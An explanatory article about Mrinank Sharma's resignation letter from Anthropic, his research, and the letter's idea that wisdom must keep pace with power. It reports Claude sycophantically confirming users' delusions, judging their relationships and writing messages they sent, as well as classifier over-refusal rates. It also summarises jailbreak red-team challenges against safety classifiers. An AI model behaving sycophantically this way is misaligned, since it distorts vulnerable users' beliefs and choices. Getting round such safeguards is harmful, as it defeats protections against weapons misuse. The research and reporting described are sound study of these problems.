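# Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation letter to Anthropic: what it says and how it has been read

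## What did Mrinank Sharma publish when he left Anthropic?

Mrinank Sharma is a machine-learning researcher and poet who led the Safeguards Research Team at the AI company Anthropic until 9 February 2026. On that day, his last at the company, he posted on X the farewell letter he had already sent to his colleagues. It is about 560 words long, with four footnotes and a poem at the end. The American Bazaar reported that it had more than a million views. In the letter, Sharma thanks his colleagues, lists his work, warns that the world is in peril from several crises at once, and explains that he is leaving to write and perhaps to study poetry. He also says, in one clause and without an example, that people at Anthropic constantly face pressure to put aside what matters most. Much of the later argument about the letter concerns that clause.

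### Sharma's job at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and pledged to put more weight on safety than their competitors did, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. The company makes Claude, a language model that people use as an assistant. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards and assessments it requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic says that more powerful models need stronger protection, so it adds security and release safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold of capability. Sharma never mentions the policy in the letter, but it is relevant to the letter's reception because it is the obvious place to find a promise specific enough to check whether Anthropic keeps its word.

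Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 (the date given in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*), a month before the policy came out. His letter says he arrived in San Francisco "two years ago", about half a year short, but he may have rounded or moved to the city some months after starting. He had previously done a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. His doctoral research began with statistical models of how public-health measures slowed the spread of COVID-19, and he later turned to language models. He also mentored outside researchers through two training programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, according to Agarwal's *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (2026).

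The same article mentions that Sharma has published a collection of poems and was influenced by the Bohemian poet Rainer Maria Rilke. Elliott adds in *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'* that Sharma describes himself in his book of poetry as a "poet, mystic and ecstatic DJ and facilitator". So the letter's literary style, which many readers found startling in a safety researcher, was not new for him.

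Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team from its start in February 2025. When Anthropic announced the team, it named him as lead alongside nine other members. They were to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and to develop automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses. They were also to build better monitoring for misuse and for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. On its research blog, Anthropic sums up the team's remit as the risks that a model poses after deployment.

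This was a research group, and only one part of the company's safety work. A larger Safeguards organization built the deployment infrastructure, put safety mechanisms into operation and maintained the policies for users. The group was meant to give that organization findings and early warnings, and nothing in the launch announcement indicates that it had a say over whether a model was released. Headlines that called Sharma Anthropic's "safety lead" or "AI safety boss" therefore make his post sound larger than it was. He was well placed to know how the company's safeguards worked and how colleagues argued about them. It is much less clear whether he also saw decisions about releases and funding up close, and he doesn't say.

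Elliott quotes Sharma's colleague Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, who publicly called the work "critical" to reaching a higher level of safety at Anthropic and other AI laboratories.

### How the letter became public

The letter began as an internal message that Sharma addressed to "Dear Colleagues". He wrote that his last day "will be" 9 February, so he finished it before that date, though he has not said which day he sent it. He published it on X on the morning of Monday 9 February. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he said that it was his last day, that he had resigned, and that he was sharing the letter he had written to explain the decision to his colleagues. The text of the letter followed as images.

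In a second post on X, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, Sharma said he would move back to the UK and let himself "become invisible" for a time.

Sharma reprinted the letter on Substack, a newsletter platform, below a short note of his own. The post, *Why I Left Anthropic*, is undated, but he opens it by saying that he left "earlier this week", which puts it no later than about 15 February. He writes that he had posted the letter on X before heading to work on his last day, that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye, and that he had not expected so many readers or invitations to podcasts and news programmes. He then announces a period of silence and a soft restart of his Substack.

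Despite its title, the note doesn't explain why he left. It mentions no incident or decision and adds nothing about the company, so readers looking for his reasons have to go to the letter.

### The X version and the Substack version

Outsiders know the text that Anthropic's staff received only through the two versions Sharma made public, one on X and one on Substack. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, printed the X version in full on 10 February, and the body of her copy matches the Substack version word for word except for a few small errors: "Al" with a lowercase L for "AI", "se" for "see", and two words run together. Software makes such errors when it reads text from an image, and the "Al" error also appears in the quotations in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, published the day Sharma posted the letter.

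Other press quotations depart further from the letter. Agarwal quotes Sharma as wanting to contribute in a way "fully aligned with his integrity", but this is a paraphrase of "fully in my integrity". Northeast Herald ends the sentence about pressures at "what matters most", omitting the last few words, in which Sharma extends the point to society at large. The Substack text is the one to use for exact wording.

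The footnotes are harder to compare because Hawley left them out. Her copy has a stray punctuation mark in three places where the software evidently misread a superscript footnote number. Two of these places match footnotes 1 and 3 on Substack. The last is at the end of the sentence on poetic and scientific truth, whereas on Substack footnote 4 is a few words earlier, on the phrase "ways of knowing". The difference doesn't affect the meaning, since the footnote names the phrase it explains.

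Footnote 1 certainly appeared on X in much its present form. Gizmodo quoted it on 9 February with "a" where Substack has "the", and Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* mentions the book that Sharma recommends in the footnote.

On Substack, footnote 2 is attached to the clause about pressures. In it, Sharma names two internal documents in which he wrote about the subject at more length, and says he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it. If readers on X saw that sentence on 9 February, they had an explanation from the start for why he gave no examples. If he added it for Substack, it looks more like a reply to the people who had spent the week complaining that he gave none.

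PC Gamer counted four footnotes in the X version, so it had a footnote 2. The early reports that looked at the notes do not give that footnote's wording, and the evidence from the surrounding text is mixed. Sharma says on Substack that he "copied" the letter, and where the two versions can be compared, as with footnote 1, they match almost word for word. This makes it more likely that the confidentiality sentence was also in the X version.

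However, the sentence makes more sense for outsiders than for the letter's first readers. Colleagues inside Anthropic might well have been able to read the two documents, and would hardly have needed an apology for their absence. Footnote 3 also refers to three people at Anthropic as "my former colleagues", an odd phrase in a letter to people Sharma was still working with. He may have edited the notes before publishing them on X or Substack. In the press, neither Gizmodo nor Landymore mentioned an agreement that restricted him, though both went through the footnotes. Gizmodo looked up who wrote the recommended book and asked whether Sharma would turn whistleblower, while Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

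Reporters' failure to mention the line on confidentiality is only weak evidence that it was missing, since they may have passed over it to write about a strange book. Without a legible copy of the X images, we can't tell whether the line was there on 9 February, and it would be unfair to fault the first day's commentators for ignoring a line they may never have seen.

### The letter from beginning to end

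Sharma gives notice in two sentences, then expresses thanks without reservation. He writes that much at Anthropic has inspired him, including his colleagues' sincere effort in a difficult situation, their willingness to make hard decisions and stand up for what is good, their intelligence, and the kindness of the company's culture.

In the next paragraph, Sharma says he has done what he came to do and lists his work. He begins with his work on sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. (Anthropic's summary of a 2023 study of the problem refers to responses that "appeal to users but are inaccurate".) He then lists his work on defences against the use of AI by bioterrorists and on putting them into production, that is, running them in the product customers use. He also lists writing one of the first AI safety cases. A safety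 case, a term from older safety engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

He says he is especially proud of two recent efforts. One was to help the company live up to its values through what he calls internal transparency mechanisms, which he does not describe. The other, his final project, examined how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity". He ends the paragraph by thanking his colleagues for their trust.

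Nevertheless, Sharma writes, it is clear to him that the time has come to move on. He begins his explanation with the state of the world, which he says is in peril from AI and bioweapons but also from a series of connected crises. In footnote 1 he gives two names for this situation, the polycrisis (several world crises that worsen one another) and the meta-crisis (the deeper common cause that some writers believe lies beneath them), and recommends a book on it, *First Principles and First Values* by David J. Temple. Gizmodo found that Temple is a pseudonym for a group of writers. In the letter's next sentence, which became one of its most quoted, Sharma writes that human wisdom must grow as fast as the human capacity to affect the world, or people will face the consequences.

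Sharma then writes that throughout his time at the company, he has seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He has seen this in himself, in the organization, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society more broadly. Footnote 2 is attached to the clause about the organization.

Sharma then explains his decision. He says that what he must do becomes clear to him through "holding this situation" and listening as best he can. In footnote 3, attached to that statement, he thinks of *The Journey*, a poem by the American poet Mary Oliver about the moment when a person knows what to do and begins. He recalls reading it aloud to three colleagues at an August 2024 retreat of the Alignment Science team, another research group at Anthropic. In the main text, he says he wants to work in a way that fits his integrity and leaves room for more of his particular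 gifts. He also wants to pursue the questions that feel essential to him, and he writes that for him "this means leaving." He describes those questions with one phrase borrowed from the poet David Whyte and another from Rilke.

The letter's longest paragraph covers Sharma's plans. It begins with him admitting that he does not know what comes next and citing a Zen saying in praise of not knowing. He wants to set aside the structures of the past few years and see what emerges. He feels drawn to writing that treats poetic truth and scientific truth as equally valid "ways of knowing", a phrase that footnote 4 credits to Rob Burbea, whom he calls a dear Dharma (Buddhist) teacher. He hopes to explore a poetry degree and to devote himself to "courageous speech", which he does not define. He also looks forward to more facilitation, coaching, community building and group work. He mentions no plans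 to join another AI company or to take up a campaign, investigation or policy job.

After a second round of thanks, he closes with one of his favourite poems, *The Way It Is* by the American poet William Stafford. In the poem, someone holds on to a thread through life while everything around it changes. Other people have trouble seeing the thread and want to know what it is. Holding it keeps the person from getting lost but doesn't protect them from grief, ageing or death, and the poem ends with the person still holding it. The poem suits a letter about a decision that he expects some people to find puzzling.

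### How much of the letter is praise, and how much criticism

Later arguments about the letter often rest on an impression of what it is mainly about, so a word count is useful. The 560 words of the Substack text, excluding the footnotes and the poem, divide roughly as follows, with shares rounded.

| Part of the letter | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks to colleagues, and the farewell | 108 | 19% |
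| His own work at Anthropic | 111 | 20% |
| The state of the world | 60 | 11% |
| Values and pressures | 44 | 8% |
| Notice and the decision to leave | 110 | 20% |
| Plans | 127 | 23% |

Only the 44 words on values and pressures could count as criticism of Anthropic, and most of them are about something wider. Sharma says he has seen the difficulty in himself, the organization and society. Only 14 words, one fortieth of the letter, are about the organization. The opening paragraph of thanks, at 72 words, is about five times as long as that, his diagnosis of the world is more than four times as long, and his plans are nine times as long.

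These figures don't show how strong the complaint is. A farewell letter to colleagues normally consists of thanks, a look back and a word about the future, and someone with a serious grievance who wanted to leave on decent terms would keep to the same form. The figures also depend on what is counted. The footnotes add about 155 words, and including the 41 in footnote 2 nearly doubles the passage on values and pressures, to 85 words. The longest footnote, by a clear margin, is about Mary Oliver's poem.

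The position of Sharma's sentence about pressures may be a better guide to its importance than its length. It comes in the paragraph that begins with "Nevertheless", between the announcement that it is time to go and the account of how he decided. He introduces the passage on values with "Moreover", which makes it a further reason in addition to the peril of the world. The sentence is brief, but it is part of his explanation of why he left, and anyone who treats it as a passing remark has to explain why he put it there.

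## What work did the letter say he had done there?

Sharma's letter lists six pieces of work at Anthropic, without titles or links. Four certainly match public documents: the research on sycophancy, the defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, the use of those defences in Anthropic's products, and the final project on how assistants affect people. The safety case is probably a report that Anthropic published in May 2025. No public document matches the internal transparency mechanisms.

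### Sycophancy and its causes

The letter's phrase "understanding AI sycophancy and its causes" resembles the title of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an October 2023 paper on which Sharma is first author, from two months after he joined. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. They then looked for a cause in the way companies train assistants. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the choice. The assistant then learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

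In existing data of this kind, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training an assistant more heavily towards answers the preference model rated highly sometimes made it less truthful. The 2023 paper concluded that human preferences were likely part of the cause of sycophancy.

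Later work supports some of this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learnt to predict text rarely gave up an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did give up answers. That further training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, and Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. Human preference is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, which is roughly what Sharma and his co-authors had concluded.

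### The defences against bioterrorism

The letter separates developing these defences from "actually putting those defences into production". The paper behind Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (3 February 2025) describes the development work, and Sharma is again its first author. In the post, Anthropic credits the method to the Safeguards Research Team.

A classifier here is a language model that checks what a user sends to Claude and what Claude writes back, and blocks the exchange if it finds prohibited material. To build one, developers first write a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, borderline but permissible, and clearly harmless. They then generate artificial requests and answers of each kind and train the classifier on them.

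Anthropic moved the classifiers into production in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as central to a stricter set of safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. Anthropic adopted these safeguards as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which fits the letter's word "bioterrorism". They are meant to stop Claude from giving extended help with such weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, they are not meant to withhold single, easily found facts, and vetted organizations with a legitimate need can get an exemption.

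Such filters refuse some harmless requests and use extra computing. An early prototype refused far too many of them. The next version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased computing use by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. ItHowever reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in the company's tests from 86% to 4.4%. A newer design checks all traffic using very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It adds about 1% to computing use and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the new design, gives the same refusal rate for real traffic.

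Anthropic's 2025 reports on the deployment are unsigned, so we have only Sharma's word for how much of that step was his. But the company cites his paper as the guide to building the classifiers, which is enough to identify the work. The research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's revised 2026 policy still commits it to these protections, including the classifiers, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

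### The safety case, and the work with no public record

The best candidate for "one of the first AI safety cases" is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which came out with Claude Opus 4. The report lists no authors and isn't labelled a safety case, so the match is only probable. But it has the form of one, since Anthropic sets out the standard its safeguards must meet and the dangers it has in mind, then argues from evidence that the safeguards are good enough.

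Anthropic considers the main danger to be a publicly known jailbreak that works on nearly any question about weapons and still gives usefully detailed answers. The company expects such a jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, because these jailbreaks are hard to find, paid bug-hunters and monitoring would reveal them, and it can retrain the classifiers quickly. In a public challenge with an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

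Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 novices had to plan a hazardous biological task. Those given a protected model and a known jailbreak did no better than those with only internet search, while those given an unprotected model did significantly better. This is weak evidence because each group had only eight people and the trial tested one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against generalizing the result to other jailbreaks. The company also admits that the classifiers in its products are smaller than those in the public challenge and may be less robust.

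Much of this evidence comes from research Sharma led, and the date is early enough to fit the phrase "one of the first". He may also have meant the fuller internal version, since the public text is redacted.

Outsiders know about the internal transparency mechanisms only from his passing mention and from footnote 2, where the title of one of the confidential documents mentions internal transparency. They can't tell from these what the mechanisms were or whether Anthropic adopted them.

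### The final project

Sharma's last study at Anthropic was *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined how conversations with Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It came out in January 2026, shortly before he left, and later appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Sharma led the project, designed and carried out all the analysis, and wrote most of the text. The paper also shares sources with the letter. It cites David J. Temple's book for the phrase "the death of our humanity", and Sharma thanks Rob Burbea, the Dharma teacher mentioned in footnote 4, in the acknowledgements.

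Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland (reality distortion), lead them to put economic needs above the environment when that isn't what they really value (value judgment distortion), or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position and that they then send (action distortion).

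It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. This is a much weaker finding than harm. By their definitions, a user who regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts counts towards the total even if the user would have reached every verdict alone.

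#### How they sampled and classified the conversations

The team took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

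The researchers compared the model's ratings with human labels, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement. The rates for severe cases depend on that boundary. The first filter also screened out about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the totals too low.

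Anthropic gives the following approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

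Each of the three severe rates is below 0.1% of conversations. In the lay summary for ICML, the researchers also put severe risks "overall" at under 0.1%. This is less certain, because the three rates would add up to about 0.14% if no conversation fell into two categories. The true total is between 0.08% and about 0.14%, depending on the overlap.

#### What the conversations looked like

In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to agree with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. It also agreed with users who believed they were prophets or divine beings. Claude rarely invented false claims outright. The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with something the user already believed. The project thus returned Sharma to sycophancy, the subject of his 2023 paper.

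In the value judgment cases, Claude typically called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said whether to leave. In the action cases, it wrote complete messages to lovers or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Users generally asked for these judgments and messages and rarely objected to them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because people also voluntarily give up their own judgment.

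The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent messages Claude had written and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases of actual value judgment distortion in the sample. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

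#### Where the rates were higher

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or about health and wellness. (The chart in Anthropic's summary has somewhat higher values, about 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%.) For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was under 1%. The 8% figure includes moderate cases, which are far more common than severe ones.

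Rates also rose with four conditions the researchers call amplifying factors: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for example during a personal crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The link between these factors and the rates is a correlation, and people in crisis may simply be more likely to ask what to do.

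#### The trend, and what users thought

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase.

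The share was already rising before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it rose sharply soon afterwards. Opus 4 was the first model to carry the bioweapons filters. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to these models, because it built up over several months. They suggest that users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or that different people were giving feedback. People may also complain less about simple failures as models improve, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated ones even if they were no more common. The rise in this sample is therefore weak evidence of a rise among users in general.

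For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

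This matters because companies use such preferences in training. The researchers tested the danger with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the replies in general. So using the preference model did little to reduce disempowering replies, but it didn't increase them either. The paper's phrase "troubling incentive structure" therefore fits the raw user ratings better than this experiment.

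The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only Claude.ai, and that other assistants, with other users, may have quite different rates. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow a person over time. Their classifiers made mistakes, and the summaries of grouped conversations were not always faithful to the originals. They ask readers to treat the results as a broad picture rather than as precise rates.

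### From one in 1,300 to 76,000 a day

A rate this low can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the conversations in their sample. They imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which at that rate would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this figure.

Other coverage used a smaller number. Banc (2026), in a commentary published two days after the letter, wrote that Sharma's team had identified "thousands" of such interactions daily. The word comes from the paper's conclusion, which says that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions occur every day. If the figure of 100 million conversations a day is right, "thousands" is a large understatement. For severe reality distortion alone, "thousands" would be accurate for a service with about 1.3 million to 13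 million conversations a day.

Both numbers are estimates. The sample of 1.5 million would contain about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion, or roughly 150 a day. The total reaches thousands a day only if moderate cases and the other two kinds of distortion are included. The 76,000 depends on a volume of conversations that the researchers chose for illustration. They call that volume conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, but they also warn against applying Claude's rates to other assistants. The safe conclusion is that any very large service with rates like Claude's would have many such conversations every day.

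### How far this work supports the letter's warnings

Sharma's claim that AI assistants "could make us less human" summarizes months of statistical work in a published study, though some readers took it for mysticism. "Could" is accurate because the study mostly measures potential. The phrase is still more sweeping than the results, since the researchers found a serious problem in a small share of conversations. The paper also cites Temple for the extreme possibility that people might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives, but no measurement in the study bears on that idea.

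The paper also connects its findings to gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles. Two of the paper's authors had helped set out this scenario in 2025. The researchers didn't test the link, which is an argument about what could happen if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone.

No such study supports the letter's broader warning that the world is in peril from a whole series of connected crises. Sharma refers readers to Temple's book for that claim. He names bioweapons in the same passage and had worked on that risk directly, but his research measured how well filters resist attempts to bypass them, not how likely a bioweapons attack is. Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that nobody could yet base a figure for that risk on solid real-world statistics.

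## What did he mean by wisdom growing in step with capability?

Sharma meant that as people gain power over the world, they have to get better at judging what to do with it, or their mistakes will become too dangerous. Others had said so for decades, and Anthropic's chief executive had published a version of the idea two weeks before the letter. Sharma differs from them mainly in the kind of wisdom he seems to have had in mind, which resembles the kind described in an unusual work of philosophy he recommends in a footnote.

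### The wording of the sentence

Sharma writes that "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world", where "our" refers to humanity. The sentence comes straight after his remark that the world is in peril, which supplied many of the headlines. He turns to Anthropic only in the next sentence, where "we" means the company's staff. He isn't calling Anthropic unwise here, though he can seem to be if "our" is also taken to mean the staff.

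He says people "appear to be approaching" a threshold, but he doesn't give a date or claim that they have reached it. The word "threshold" implies that until now humanity could get by with its wisdom lagging behind its power, and that soon it won't be able to. He doesn't say what the consequences would be if wisdom fails to keep up.

The "capacity to affect the world" also covers much more than the abilities of AI models. It includes bioweapons, which he has just mentioned, and presumably vaccines and power stations.

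Finally, Sharma says wisdom is what has to change. If wisdom can grow only slowly, people could also keep it in step with capability by gaining capability more slowly, but he doesn't draw that conclusion in the letter.

### The polycrisis, the meta-crisis and Temple's book

In footnote 1, Sharma writes of a "poly-crisis" with a "meta-crisis" beneath it. His own work provides an example of two crises that worsen each other, since a capable AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. He doesn't list the others, but the foreword to Temple's *Homo Amor Manifesto* (2025), a later edition of the book he recommends, lists crises of health, AI, population, the environment, security and information, and traces them all to a "meaning crisis". The list comes from the two business leaders who wrote the foreword, not from Sharma, but it gives an idea of what readers of the book would understand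 by his phrase.

The main writers behind the pen name David J. Temple are Marc Gafni and Zak Stein, and Ken Wilber joined them for this book. In *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, Temple uses "meta-crisis" for the connected crises themselves and describes them as a "crisis of maturation". Temple writes that humanity must develop wisdom about value "commensurate with our technological power" or expect to destroy itself. This is so close to Sharma's sentence that the book is a likely source.

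Temple argues that technology now lets people destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or synthetic biology, or by wrecking the ecosystems they depend on. To prevent this they must act together, which requires some agreement about what matters. In Temple's view, modern culture has no basis for such an agreement because it treats values as prices or human inventions. Temple therefore wants a new shared "Story of Value" that is true as well as useful, and holds that value is a real feature of the universe that existed before life did.

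Temple also has a theory of how societies change. It divides a society into infrastructure (buildings and technology), social structure (laws, contracts and governments) and superstructure (worldviews and values). Temple concedes that all three influence one another, but calls the superstructure the root cause. On this theory, the most effective way to change a society's course is to change the story it tells about the universe.

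The claim about technology is sound and doesn't depend on any theory of value. The claim that people need a shared account of value before they can act together is much weaker. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had very different worldviews, yet both went to great lengths to resist the hawks on their own side, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) recounts in *The Precipice*. They only had to agree that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Temple could reply that they escaped one war but left the weapons in place, and a lasting solution may indeed need more agreement than a single crisis does. But people can agree on dangers and rules without agreeing on the nature of the cosmos.

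A belief isn't true just because it would be useful for everyone to hold it. In the introduction, Temple supports the reality of value largely by redescribing science. For instance, Temple writes that the particles in an atom "feel" and recognize each other, and defines intimacy with an equation that Temple says isn't maths. None of this predicts anything that ordinary physics and chemistry don't. Temple promises the full arguments in later volumes. *A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, an essay that compares Temple's project with two similarly motivated ones, criticizes the project for ambiguous distinctions and one-sided goodness.

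Sharma's sentence depends only on the claim about technology. Someone can reject everything Temple says about atoms and still accept that growing power calls for better judgment. It is also hard to tell how much of the book Sharma accepts, since he says only that it is "probably" his favourite resource on the subject. Gizmodo fairly called the threat in the letter "vague and mostly undefined", but the book describes it more clearly.

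### Wisdom as a sense of what matters

The book suggests what Sharma meant by wisdom. For Temple, it is chiefly wisdom about value, which a very clever person could lack. Sharma's last study at Anthropic includes a similar idea, "valueception", a person's capacity to sense directly what matters to them. Sharma and his colleagues take the term from the writer Iain McGilchrist. In *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank*, McGilchrist traces it to the philosopher Max Scheler and explains it as grasping the value of something before one has any way to calculate it. He also quotes a message Sharma sent him around the time of the resignation, which said that Sharma was studying how AI assistants "could limit people's abilities to valuecept".

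If this is what Sharma meant by wisdom, he may have feared that AI would give people more power while weakening their ability to use it well. That would connect the sentence about wisdom to his final project, although he doesn't make that connection in the letter. The study gives this fear only limited support, since it looked at single conversations.

Sharma also seems to differ from Temple about whose values count. Temple wants a "universal grammar of value", with room for individual expression. Sharma and colleagues describe values as inherently personal, something each person must discover, and warn that even a well-meaning AI could disempower people by substituting its judgments for theirs.

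### Earlier versions of the idea

Sharma's idea was already familiar by 2026. He doesn't cite the astronomer Carl Sagan or Ord, but both had made a similar argument. In a 1990s passage that Ord quotes, Sagan says that people "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord blames a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. He also quotes a sitting US president who warned that technology could doom humanity unless human institutions made equal progress.

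Ord is more specific than Sharma. He says humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, at about one in 100 for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. These are best guesses, which he gives because a phrase like "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. He expects the risk to be even higher next century if power continues to outgrow wisdom.

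Ord thinks humanity crossed the threshold when it exploded the first atomic bomb, whereas Sharma thinks it is still approaching one. They may have different thresholds in mind. Ord means the point at which people became able to destroy themselves. He thinks they have survived since then partly by luck, and Sharma may mean the point at which luck will no longer be enough.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

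Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also starts from Sagan in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He recalls a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems have "the maturity to wield it". He ends by hoping that people will find the strength and wisdom to prevail.

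Sharma's sentence is almost the same, with "wisdom" in place of "maturity", so it is no evidence that he had fallen out with the company's leadership over the danger. Amodei was, if anything, more explicit, writing that terrorists using AI could kill millions. He also shared Sharma's concern about what AI does to its users, and imagined AI systems that "puppet" people by telling them what to do at every moment.

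The two men differ more in how they see the problem. Amodei focuses on AI, while Sharma treats it as one crisis among several. Amodei sorts the risks into five categories and proposes defences, such as denying advanced chips to autocracies and taxing the wealth that AI creates. He also warns against discussing AI risk in language reminiscent of religion, and much of Temple's book is written in such language.

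Amodei also argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable." If one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. At most he hopes for a slight moderation, in which chip controls delay the autocracies by a few years and democracies use the time to build more carefully. Sharma doesn't take a position on whether AI can be slowed, and his sentence about wisdom is compatible with either view.

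### A numerical illustration

A calculation with invented figures, not taken from any of these writers, shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose a society makes 100 decisions in a decade, each with a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. For *n* decisions, each with a chance *p* of disaster, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

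| Decisions | Chance of disaster in each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

If new technology raises the number of decisions to 1,000, the risk rises to about 63%, even though each decision is as safe as before. Halving the chance of disaster in each decision still leaves a risk of 39%. To get back to 9.5%, people must make each decision ten times safer, which is what growth "in equal measure" would mean here.

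The example also shows that Sharma, taken literally, asks for too little, because lasting safety would require wisdom to grow faster than power. A society that holds its risk at 9.5% per decade has about a 50% chance of disaster within seven decades. Ord says that humanity can't survive many centuries with a risk like his one in six. At one in six per century, its chance of surviving four centuries would be slightly under half.

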